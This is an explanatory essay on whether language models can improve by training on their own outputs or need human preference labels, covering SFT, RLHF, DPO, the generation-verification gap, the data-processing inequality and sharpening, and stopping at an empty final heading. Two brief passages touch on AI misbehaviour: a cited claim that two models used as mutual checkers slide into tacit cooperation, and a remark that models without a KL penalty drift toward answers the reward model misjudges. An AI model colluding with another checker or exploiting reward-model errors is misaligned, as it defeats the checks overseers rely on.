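# Can a language model improve by training on its own outputs, or does it need human preference labels?

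## The question, and who supplies each part of a training example

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then moves on to the governorship of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through further training, answers the same prompt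 in two sentences and stops.

That further training, known as post-training, requires examples, which can come from the model or from people. A developer can cheaply have the model answer thousands of questions and then train it on its answers. People can instead read the model's answers and say which are better, but this is more expensive. Lambert estimates that one such judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Some argue that using the model's own output is a false economy, because a model that is already good learns little from it and only fresh human judgements can correct the remaining flaws. Whether they are right depends on details that the term "self-training" (training a model on outputs it generated) tends to obscure.

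### Training on answers and training on comparisons

The plainest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects prompts, pairs each prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the answer becomes more probable. If $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of the answer after everything before it, the loss (the number that training drives down) is

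$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected pairs. In words, SFT pushes up the probability of each token in the answer, and because probabilities sum to one, it pushes down whatever else could have stood in that place. The answer is the training target, the output that the example pushes the model to produce. SFT has no way to mark a target as bad. It also does very little with a target that the model already rates as near-certain: a token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

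Good answers are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, a judgement called a preference label. The usual way to train on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers, which gave OpenAI a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked outputs from OpenAI's own models for 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$ instead of text.

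Reward models usually rest on an assumption about choice that goes by the name of Bradley–Terry: the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training fits the scores so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The objective is

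$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen starting copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that without the penalty, the model can drift to answers on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate, or settle on a handful of high-scoring answers. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT, trained this way, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

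Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers. What remains is a loss on pairs. Let $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised an answer's log probability above its starting value (a negative number if it has fallen). With $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

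$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its gradient has one term that raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and another that lowers the likelihood of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The net result can look different, though, because the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin starts at zero and the loss at 0.69. If the log probability of the preferred answer then falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 25, the loss drops to 0.13, even though the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely. Lambert says that both probabilities often fall in practice, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*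 (2026) describes a tendency for both to head towards zero. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and counts it as benign when the answers that gain are as good as the preferred one. A preference label therefore specifies which of two answers to favor, but not what the model should write instead.

### Prompt, answer, judgement

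In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive one update rule for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Every method takes a prompt and an answer, then adjusts the answer's log probability, with a coefficient setting the direction and strength of the update. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. If a developer samples answers from the model and keeps only the correct ones, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative. A training example therefore has a prompt, an answer and a judgement, and each can come from a different source.

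In RLHF, people show the model how to answer during the SFT stage, and afterwards the model does most of the writing. InstructGPT's contractors ranked text from OpenAI's own models, and the 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage had no human labels, because the model wrote the answers and a reward model scored them. Rafailov and colleagues likewise describe a pipeline that samples both answers in a pair from the SFT model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) treats model-written responses as part of the standard RLHF loop. Lambert explains that models have different writing habits, so labels are most useful on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, which practitioners call on-policy data.

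The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 are exceptions. Lambert notes that they learned from pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny Qwen model wrote the rejected one. Ordinarily, though, RLHF uses both the model's own outputs and human labels, so the dispute is over who judges the outputs. The DPO formula does not depend on who the judge is, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* describes the annotator as "a human, or a strong LLM".

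The table sets out the main arrangements, with the least outside information at the top.

| Arrangement | Who writes the answers | Who judges them | What enters from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw self-training | The model | Nobody | The prompts |
| Self-filtered answers | The model | The same model, keeping or dropping each answer | The prompts and the checking instructions |
| The model judging its own pairs | The model | The same model, picking a winner | The prompts and the judging instructions |
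| Feedback from another model or from written principles | Usually the model | Another model, or the same model applying principles that people wrote | What the other model learned elsewhere, or the content of the principles |
| Reference solutions or program checks | Usually the model | An answer key, a test suite, a proof checker | Whether the answer is correct, where a check exists |
| Human labels | Usually the model | People, or a reward model that learned from their choices | Human judgement, including on matters no program can check |

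The table's order is rough. Self-filtering and self-judging add about the same amount of outside information, and a good test suite can provide more information about whether code works than a tired labeler can. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model compare answers against written principles, belongs in the fourth row, though people wrote the principles. Human demonstrations for SFT are not in the table because people supply the answer itself.

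Even in the top row, people make some of the choices. For example, in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took one answer from the model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and ran SFT on the rest. People had chosen the problems, and the researchers chose sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) belongs one row down. The model writes several solutions to each question, checks them through a series of prompts, and trains on those that pass. The result still depends on how hard and how varied the starting questions are.

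The terms used in the literature don't match these rows. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a process as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human supervision, even when it uses teacher models, reward models or outside verifiers. By that definition, every row above the last can qualify, so a gain reported as "self-improvement" may come from an outside tool such as a compiler.

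### One prompt, three rows

Suppose a user asks a model, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" Seven times in ten, the model writes a long, confident answer with a thirty-day legal deadline that applies only in some places. The other three times, it writes a short answer that asks where the user lives.

In raw self-training, the developer samples one answer, probably the long one, and SFT raises the probability of its tokens. Across many such prompts, the training set contains about seven confident answers for every three cautious ones, which is the mix the model already produces, and nothing in the data marks the deadline as a mistake.

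In self-judging, the developer draws one answer of each sort, asks the same model which is better, and trains on its choice with DPO. If the model picks the long answer, training makes the mistake more common. This is plausible, since Lambert reports that model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. But the model could also pick the short answer, because noticing that a reply depends on a missing fact may be easier than remembering to ask for it. Self-judging can help to the extent that filtering the model's answers by its own scores raises their average quality (the generation-verification gap).

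With human labels, the two answers and the loss stay the same. A labeler who knows that deposit rules vary picks the short answer, and DPO moves the model toward it instead of the long one. The only outside input is the labeler's choice between the two texts. That choice can be wrong, since a hurried labeler may well be impressed by the long answer, and Lambert lists a taste for verbosity and for flattery among the biases of human preference data. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model-made labels have little noise and more bias. Averaging over many labels removes noise but not a bias that every label shares.

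### The argument under test

Training a model that already answers well on its own answers changes it little, because it already gives most of those answers high probability. Its remaining flaws are mostly in answers it gives with high confidence. Having the model judge its own answers will not expose these flaws, because a model that could reliably detect such a flaw would seldom have produced it. Filtering and self-judging therefore only reuse what the model already contains, and errors compound over repeated rounds. Correction has to come from outside the model. Programs can provide it for arithmetic and code, but no program can judge tact, usefulness or openness about uncertainty, so people have to. Their labels must also be fresh, because each round of training changes which mistakes the model makes.

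Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, formalize the middle of this argument. They call a training loop information-closed when its only inputs are the model's own output and random chance, and prove that such a loop cannot increase the model's information about the task. They also describe unfinished work of their own in which a judge model inferred its own grading criteria and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it was grading never changed. They give no figures, so this is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) goes further and rules out a second model as the checker, arguing that two models tend to slide into tacit cooperation.

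Concern about training a model on its own outputs predates language models. In pseudo-labelling, a researcher trains a classifier on a small labelled dataset, runs it over unlabelled data, treats its most confident predictions as true labels and trains it again. This can work well. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, became more accurate by training on its own high-confidence predictions mixed with experimental data. But confident errors enter the training set as truth, and confident correct predictions add little new information. The same method and concern apply to language models. STaR, from 2022, had a model write out its reasoning on problems and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Later that year, a 540-billion-parameter model improved at school mathematics by training on answers that agreed with the majority of its own samples, with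 no correct answers to check against.

The weakest step in the argument is from needing a signal from outside the model to needing one from humans. Li and colleagues' theorem requires only a signal that the model's own output does not determine, and they list test programs, environments and fixed rubrics as suitable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B and 70B models improved a good deal when trained on coding data from a larger model, but that training the 405B model on its own data did not help and could make it worse, as the argument predicts for a strong model. Meta's remedy was to run the code and feed back the results, without using preference labels.

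There is also evidence that a model can improve substantially by training on its own answers. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct only on its own unchecked answers, and its score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3% with one attempt per problem. However, *Self-Verified Distillation* reports that training on unfiltered answers can hurt performance.

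Yang and colleagues argue instead that once a model matches its labelers in some domain, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it, so the training signal has to come from somewhere else. Commercial practice only partly supports this. Lambert reports that academic work finds model-made preference labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

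## Why a good model's own answers carry little signal in theory

If a developer samples answers from a model and trains on all of them unchanged, a short calculation shows that the average update is zero, whether the model is good or bad. This result is broader than the argument under test, which is that a good model learns little from its own answers. The model's quality matters only when something selects among the answers.

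### Why the average update is zero

SFT moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the one that raises the log probability of the target $y$ fastest. If the targets are draws from the model itself, the average direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

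The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one, so changing the parameters cannot change the sum. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity and studies when it does not hold.

The landlord question shows how the updates cancel. Suppose a single number $z$ sets the probability of the long, confident answer at $\sigma(z) = 0.7$, leaving 0.3 for the short answer. Each long answer in the training set raises $z$ by 0.3, and each short one lowers it by 0.7. With seven long answers and three short ones, the total change is $7 \times 0.3 - 3 \times 0.7 = 0$, because the more common answer changes $z$ by less each time.

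A real sample will not match the model's mix exactly. Eight long answers and two short ones leave a net push of 1.0 toward the long answer. If the next batch comes from the changed model, nothing restores the old mix. The drift would average out over many runs, but a developer has only one. Li and colleagues show that if the samples keep coming from a frozen copy instead, then when the model has departed slightly from the copy, the average update points back toward it.

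The identity also assumes that the loss sums over the tokens of an answer, but many programs average over them. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with two possible answers, a one-token answer with probability $p$ and a two-token answer with probability $1-p$. Dividing each answer's gradient by its length leaves an average gradient of $p(1-p)/2$ toward the shorter answer, whether or not it is correct.

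Apart from such accidents, a systematic change has to come from filtering the answers, weighting them or sampling them differently. The usual way to alter sampling is to change the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If the choice between the two landlord answers came down to one token, sampling at temperature 0.5 would raise the long answer's share from 70% to 84%, and training on those samples at temperature 1 would push the model toward that answer. This training signal needs no labels, but here it strengthens the mistake. Zhang and colleagues' programming gains from unchecked answers also relied on altered sampling, which cut off unlikely tokens.

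Li and colleagues came close to testing this directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own unchecked answers to math questions, drawing each new batch from the updated model. Their score is the chance that one, eight or 32 samples include a correct answer, averaged over the three sample counts and six benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 38.2 at temperature 1 and 43.7 at its best temperature. Sampling and training at temperature 1 throughout raised the score to 44.6, while starting with cooler samples raised it to 55.0. Most of the gain therefore required altered sampling, as the identity predicts, but about six points did not. Token averaging might explain those six points, but the paper does not establish this.

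Training a model on its own outputs, sampled at a lower temperature, can do more than permanently lower its temperature, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues train a two-parameter model on lower-temperature samples of its own choices in one situation. Its success rate in another situation rises from 0.475 to 0.587, although no temperature setting could have raised the original model's rate above 0.5. But the training data doesn't determine which choice is right in that second situation, and if it is the opposite one, the same training lowers the success rate from 0.525 to 0.413.

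Weighting gives the developer more control. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) works out the gradient when each answer $y$ carries a reward $\mu(y)$. At the start of a batch, the push on an answer's raw score is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\mu(y) - J\big),$$

where $J$ is the model's average reward. Answers that earn more than average gain probability and the rest lose it. If all answers earn the same, every term vanishes and the zero returns. A filter is the special case in which every reward is 1 or 0. So everything turns on where the rewards come from, and on whether they track quality.

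### What the data-processing inequality rules out

If the model itself supplies the rewards, it is natural to object that nothing new has come in. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and the inequality states that processing $A$ cannot increase it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to self-training. Let $X$ be the capability that the model is meant to acquire and $P_t$ its parameters after round $t$. The model generates data $Q_t$ from $P_t$ and random noise, and training turns $P_t$ and $Q_t$ into $P_{t+1}$. Then

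$$I(X;P_{t+1})\le I(X;P_t).$$

The new parameters carry no more information about $X$ than the old ones. This holds for any training algorithm, including one with a filter, as long as the model is the loop's only source of information about $X$. Li, Sun and Deng's theorem about information-closed loops has the same form. Wang and colleagues note that external data or checks against the true answers break the assumption. A developer's choice of prompts can also break it, since ten thousand real user questions contain information about what users need.

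The inequality is correct, but it limits information, not accuracy. The clues of a sudoku puzzle determine its solution, so the solved grid contains no information beyond the clues, yet solving it still takes work. Similarly, suppose a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to that question. Training it to always give its most frequent answer would raise its accuracy to 100% without adding any information about the questions.

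*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) doubts that self-improvement is near without added symbolic methods, but accepts that extra computation can improve access to information already present. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, similarly describe self-improvement as extracting "hidden knowledge" that the model has but seldom uses, which is the idea behind sharpening. The inequality therefore cannot determine whether a model can improve further by training on its own outputs, because that depends on how well the model recognizes good answers that it does not reliably write.

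### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into something measurable. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a model $f$. A verifier $g$ scores each answer, and a weight function $w$ turns the scores into weights, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the weights and rescaling them gives a new distribution, $f[w_g]$. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in average quality:

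$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w_g])-J(f).$$

Self-improvement is the case where $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The gap is positive if, on every prompt, the weights correlate positively with true quality. It is zero if the model's answers to each prompt all have the same quality, since selecting among them then makes no difference. The gap measures only the improvement from selection, and the model must still be trained to reproduce the selected answers.

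Song and colleagues point out a difficulty with strong models. If a model is already 99% accurate, the gap cannot exceed one percentage point, and the remaining wrong answers are probably subtle, so even that point may require a very good verifier. They therefore define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{J_x(f[w_g])-J_x(f)}{U_{\max}-J_x(f)}\right],$$

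where $J_x$ is average quality on prompt $x$ and $U_{\max}$ is the best possible score.

They measured both quantities in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once, using one of several prompts. The results below are for Qwen-2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model scored each answer from 1 to 10 and gave a short justification, and the filter kept answers that scored at least 8.

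| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap grows roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap shows no such trend. The growth in the relative gap is evidence against the argument that a good model's own answers carry little signal. A larger model writes fewer bad answers, but its own judgement removes a larger share of them. That share is still modest, about a seventh for the 72B model.

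Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, because nearly every way of asking them to judge produced a gap of zero or less. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model supports this conclusion, with 11% accuracy and almost no gain from any method. But the 0.5B Qwen-2 model gained more than three points when the filter ranked answers by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". With the same method, the much larger Qwen-1.5 14B lost more than five points. Asking for a written justification gave more consistent results.

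The scaling trend comes from pretrained models, but the dispute is about models that have already been post-trained. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the study on chat versions, the trend disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It held only for Llama-2, where three models are weak evidence of a trend. They suggest that some newer chat models may already have gained part of the benefit from a self-improvement step in their training.

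Filtering barely helped on some tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, but filtering never added a full percentage point. Song and colleagues reason that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, and that rereading its answer does not supply a missing fact.

Even when a task is easy to check in principle, self-verification helps only if the model can do the checking. Checking a filled Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one, but filtering helped only some models. On 4×4 puzzles, it raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not improve the 7B model or Llama-3 70B.

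### Facts, taste and test code

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the result on facts. The researchers trained eight models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with ten paraphrases of each. They invented the facts so that they could control how often each model saw each one. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to state the fact and to say whether a proposed answer was right. The models consistently learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more exposure, although Phi-4 Mini kept one throughout.

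The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Davidson and colleagues asked about stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, listed here from most to least covered on the web. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

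Both studies can be right. A set of ordinary trivia questions may contain few facts that a model can recognize but not state. The methods also differed, in that Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers with a single word, whereas Davidson and colleagues let models reason first and used wrong answers supplied by the researchers. A model is probably worse at rejecting its own wrong answers than ones that a researcher made up.

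Davidson and colleagues also found that verification can fail even when generation succeeds. When they retrained models on a changed fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A filter built on such a model would let outdated answers through.

Factual gaps differ from computational ones, as in sudoku, and from aesthetic ones, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally, without a measurement, that the aesthetic gap should be especially wide because creative work has to be both good and new, which makes it harder to find. The paper also acknowledges that a judge of creative work is only approximate, so selection raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good result.

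Language models are sometimes better at generating than at judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which they were better at writing test oracles (statements of what a program should output) than at classifying which oracles were correct. The paper itself focuses on models that have to write out the full set of acceptable answers and silently leave some out. Because writing criteria is itself generation, a model that judges answers by criteria it wrote may lose the advantage judging has over generating.

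### What a filter does to accuracy

A simple formula connects these measurements to training. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and its verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Among 1,000 answers with $p=0.5$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, the verifier accepts 450 of the 500 right answers and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so 450 of the 600 accepted answers, or 75%, are right. The table keeps $a$ at 0.9 and varies $p$ and $b$.

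| Accuracy before filtering | $b=0.3$ | $b=0.6$ | $b=0.9$ | $b=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |

With $b=0.3$, the gain shrinks from 25 points to 6.4 and then to 0.7, even though the share of errors that the filter removes rises from half to about two thirds. A good model has few errors to remove, so its gain would be small with any verifier. Self-judging becomes useless when $b$ reaches $a$, because the verifier then accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. When $b$ exceeds $a$, filtering does harm, as it did for Qwen-1.5 14B.

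The reward formula given earlier implies that if "right" and "wrong" are the only two answers, the training signal toward the right one has strength $p(1-p)(a-b)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. With $a-b$ fixed at 0.6, this is 0.15 for a model that is right half the time and about 0.006 for one that is right 99% of the time, which is about 25 times weaker. The signal also disappears when $p$ is zero, because the model never produces a right answer for even a perfect verifier to accept.

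*Phantom Gains* (2026) reports an experiment near that extreme. Models trained on their own filtered answers learned to solve zero to two problems from a pool they had almost never solved before, even when the filter used the true answers. With an external teacher and the same amount of training data, they solved eight to eleven.

The formula optimistically assumes that the filter treats all right answers alike. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) derives the same kind of mixture for filters that remove noisy tokens, and states explicitly that the filter's decisions must not depend on content within the clean data. A verifier that accepts only right answers in a familiar style would pass the accuracy test but still skew the training set.

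### Why a judge with different errors helps

For a strong model, the benefit of filtering therefore depends on how often the judge accepts the few wrong answers that remain. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 1,000 answers. Two are slips, and eight are errors that it repeats when it judges. If it accepts 10% of the slips and 90% of the repeated errors, $b$ is 0.74. With $a=0.9$, filtering only cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.82%.

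Suppose an outside judge is less reliable overall, accepting only 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones of either kind. It misjudges about 20% of all answers, compared with 11% for the model. Keeping only the answers it accepts still lowers the error rate to 0.38%. Rejecting right answers only requires some extra sampling, provided they are not all of one type. A judge can therefore be worse than the model on average and still improve it, as long as the two do not fail on the same answers.

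The available evidence supports this, with limits. Song and colleagues paired different models as writer and judge. A more capable judge widened the gap, while a more capable writer narrowed it because its errors were harder to spot. Having a small model judge a large one did not reliably help. Even different ways of questioning the same model are partly independent. For Qwen-2 72B, three separate judging methods each gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gained 3.7.

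Two models from different companies are not fully independent either. Davidson and colleagues found that on stock-index prices, where GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, the two failed together more than twice as often as expected by chance. People also share some errors, such as popular misconceptions, with models that learned from human writing. Under the formula, a judge adds signal by rejecting what the model wrongly accepts, whether the judge is a person or a program.

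### Mistakes and missing instructions

So far, this section has assumed a fixed standard for what counts as a right answer. But a good model's remaining flaws are of two kinds, which the argument for human labels doesn't distinguish. Sometimes the model fails to meet a known requirement, such as when it makes an arithmetic error or states a local legal deadline as if it applied everywhere. In other cases, the model lacks information about what people want. A tenant asking about a deadline might prefer that the model ask where they live or list the rules for several places, and neither response is a factual mistake.

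When a model makes an ordinary mistake, a standard for the right answer already exists, and the model may know enough to apply it. A self-check, a calculator or another model can help. But when an instruction is missing, the model can judge only by its own standard. If a company wants plain paragraphs and the model rates paragraphs and bullet points equally, the model's verifier accepts both equally often, so $a = b$ however many samples are drawn. In the data-processing inequality, the company's preference is an $X$ about which neither the parameters nor the prompts contain any information.

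Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, makes a version of this point about machine learning generally. He imagines replacing human labels by trying every possible labeling of a large dataset, training a model on each, and keeping the one that does best on a small trusted set. With two classes and $n$ items there are $2^n$ labelings, so 30 items allow more than a billion, and faster computers do not change the exponential growth. This argument has little bearing on language models, since no developer searches this way. His claim that labels express what people intend, and that somebody has to specify that intent somewhere, is more relevant.

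Even so, this does not yet show that a model needs a steady supply of fresh human labels. The company could write "use paragraphs" in the instructions once. Makrehchi himself allows a small human-made core that models then extend to far more data, with people checking for drift. Models have also learned a good deal from their training text about what people want, so few preferences are wholly unknown to them. Labels are most useful where people can recognize what they want but would struggle to write it down.

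### Human labels at 99% accuracy

The arithmetic that weakens self-training also applies to human checkers. Someone who checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers from a model that is right 99% of the time will see about ten errors. If they misjudge 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, they will catch nine or ten of the errors but also reject about 50 right answers. Only about one in six of the answers they reject will be wrong.

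Preference labels have the same problem. A comparison can identify the correct answer only if one of the two is right and the other wrong. For two independent draws from a model with accuracy $p$, this happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 500 pairs in 1,000 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 20 when $p$ is 0.99, and fewer still if the errors cluster on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. At 0.99, the other 980 or so labels mostly record which of two correct answers someone preferred. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgement, each useful pair then costs at least $50.

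Labeling prompts at random is inefficient because errors are rarely spread evenly. If a model gets 1% of all prompts wrong and half of those errors fall on 2% of the prompts, its error rate on that 2% is 25%. Labeling 1,000 of those prompts would find about 250 errors, compared with about ten in a random sample of the same size. This is the argument for targeted labeling, though the developer first has to find the right prompts.

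The 99% figure is irrelevant to missing instructions, since a model can be factually correct every time and still answer in a way people dislike. If it writes the unwanted kind of answer 70% of the time and the wanted kind 30%, then 42% of random pairs contain one of each, and a few hundred labels can show which kind people prefer. But if it never writes the wanted kind, comparing its own answers won't reveal what is missing, and someone has to demonstrate it or ask for it in words.

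## How a model can still gain by favouring its best answers

Training a model on its own outputs adds no information about the task, but it can greatly reduce the computation needed to use knowledge the model already has. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between scoring an answer and searching for one. A model can quickly compute the probability of a finished answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable answer is much harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method solves every instance efficiently.

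A model that writes token by token can miss its most probable answer, even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it spreads its probability evenly over six continuations, while after "No" it always continues the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and ends at an answer with probability 0.1, although the answer that starts with "No" has probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues show that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer when that answer has more than half of the total probability. Training that raises its probability above half therefore lets the model produce it in a single greedy pass, without a search that takes much more compute.

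### Self-reward and sharpening

A self-reward is a score that a model gives its own answers without outside help. Huang and colleagues mostly study the simplest one, the log probability of the whole answer under the starting model:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x).$$

Sharpening is any training that moves probability toward answers with a high self-reward. Let $y^\star(x)$ be the starting model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. Huang and colleagues call a trained model $\hat\pi$ $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

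$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.4$, for example, the trained model must give the original model's favorite answer at least 60% of the probability on at least 95% of prompts. The definition doesn't require that answer to be correct. The theory covers how to reach the favorite answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is any good.

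The first algorithm, SFT-Sharpening, samples $N$ answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers. The model learns to produce in one attempt what previously took $N$ attempts and a selection step.

Their other algorithm, RLHF-Sharpening, takes the RLHF objective and puts the self-reward in place of the reward model's score. It can run on pairs of answers, much like DPO, but without a winner and a loser. For each pair $(y,y')$, training adjusts the model until $\beta\,[s_\theta(y)-s_\theta(y')]$ matches the difference between the two self-rewards, where $s_\theta$ is again the rise in log probability since the start. The exact optimum raises every answer's probability to a power and rescales:

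$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) notes that some researchers sample directly from this same distribution, with no training, to improve reasoning. It also shows that lowering the temperature does not produce this distribution. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of starting with "Yes" from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers ($\alpha=2$) instead raises the "No" answer from 40% to 73%, because the 60% for "Yes" is split among six answers.

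### Coverage and exploration

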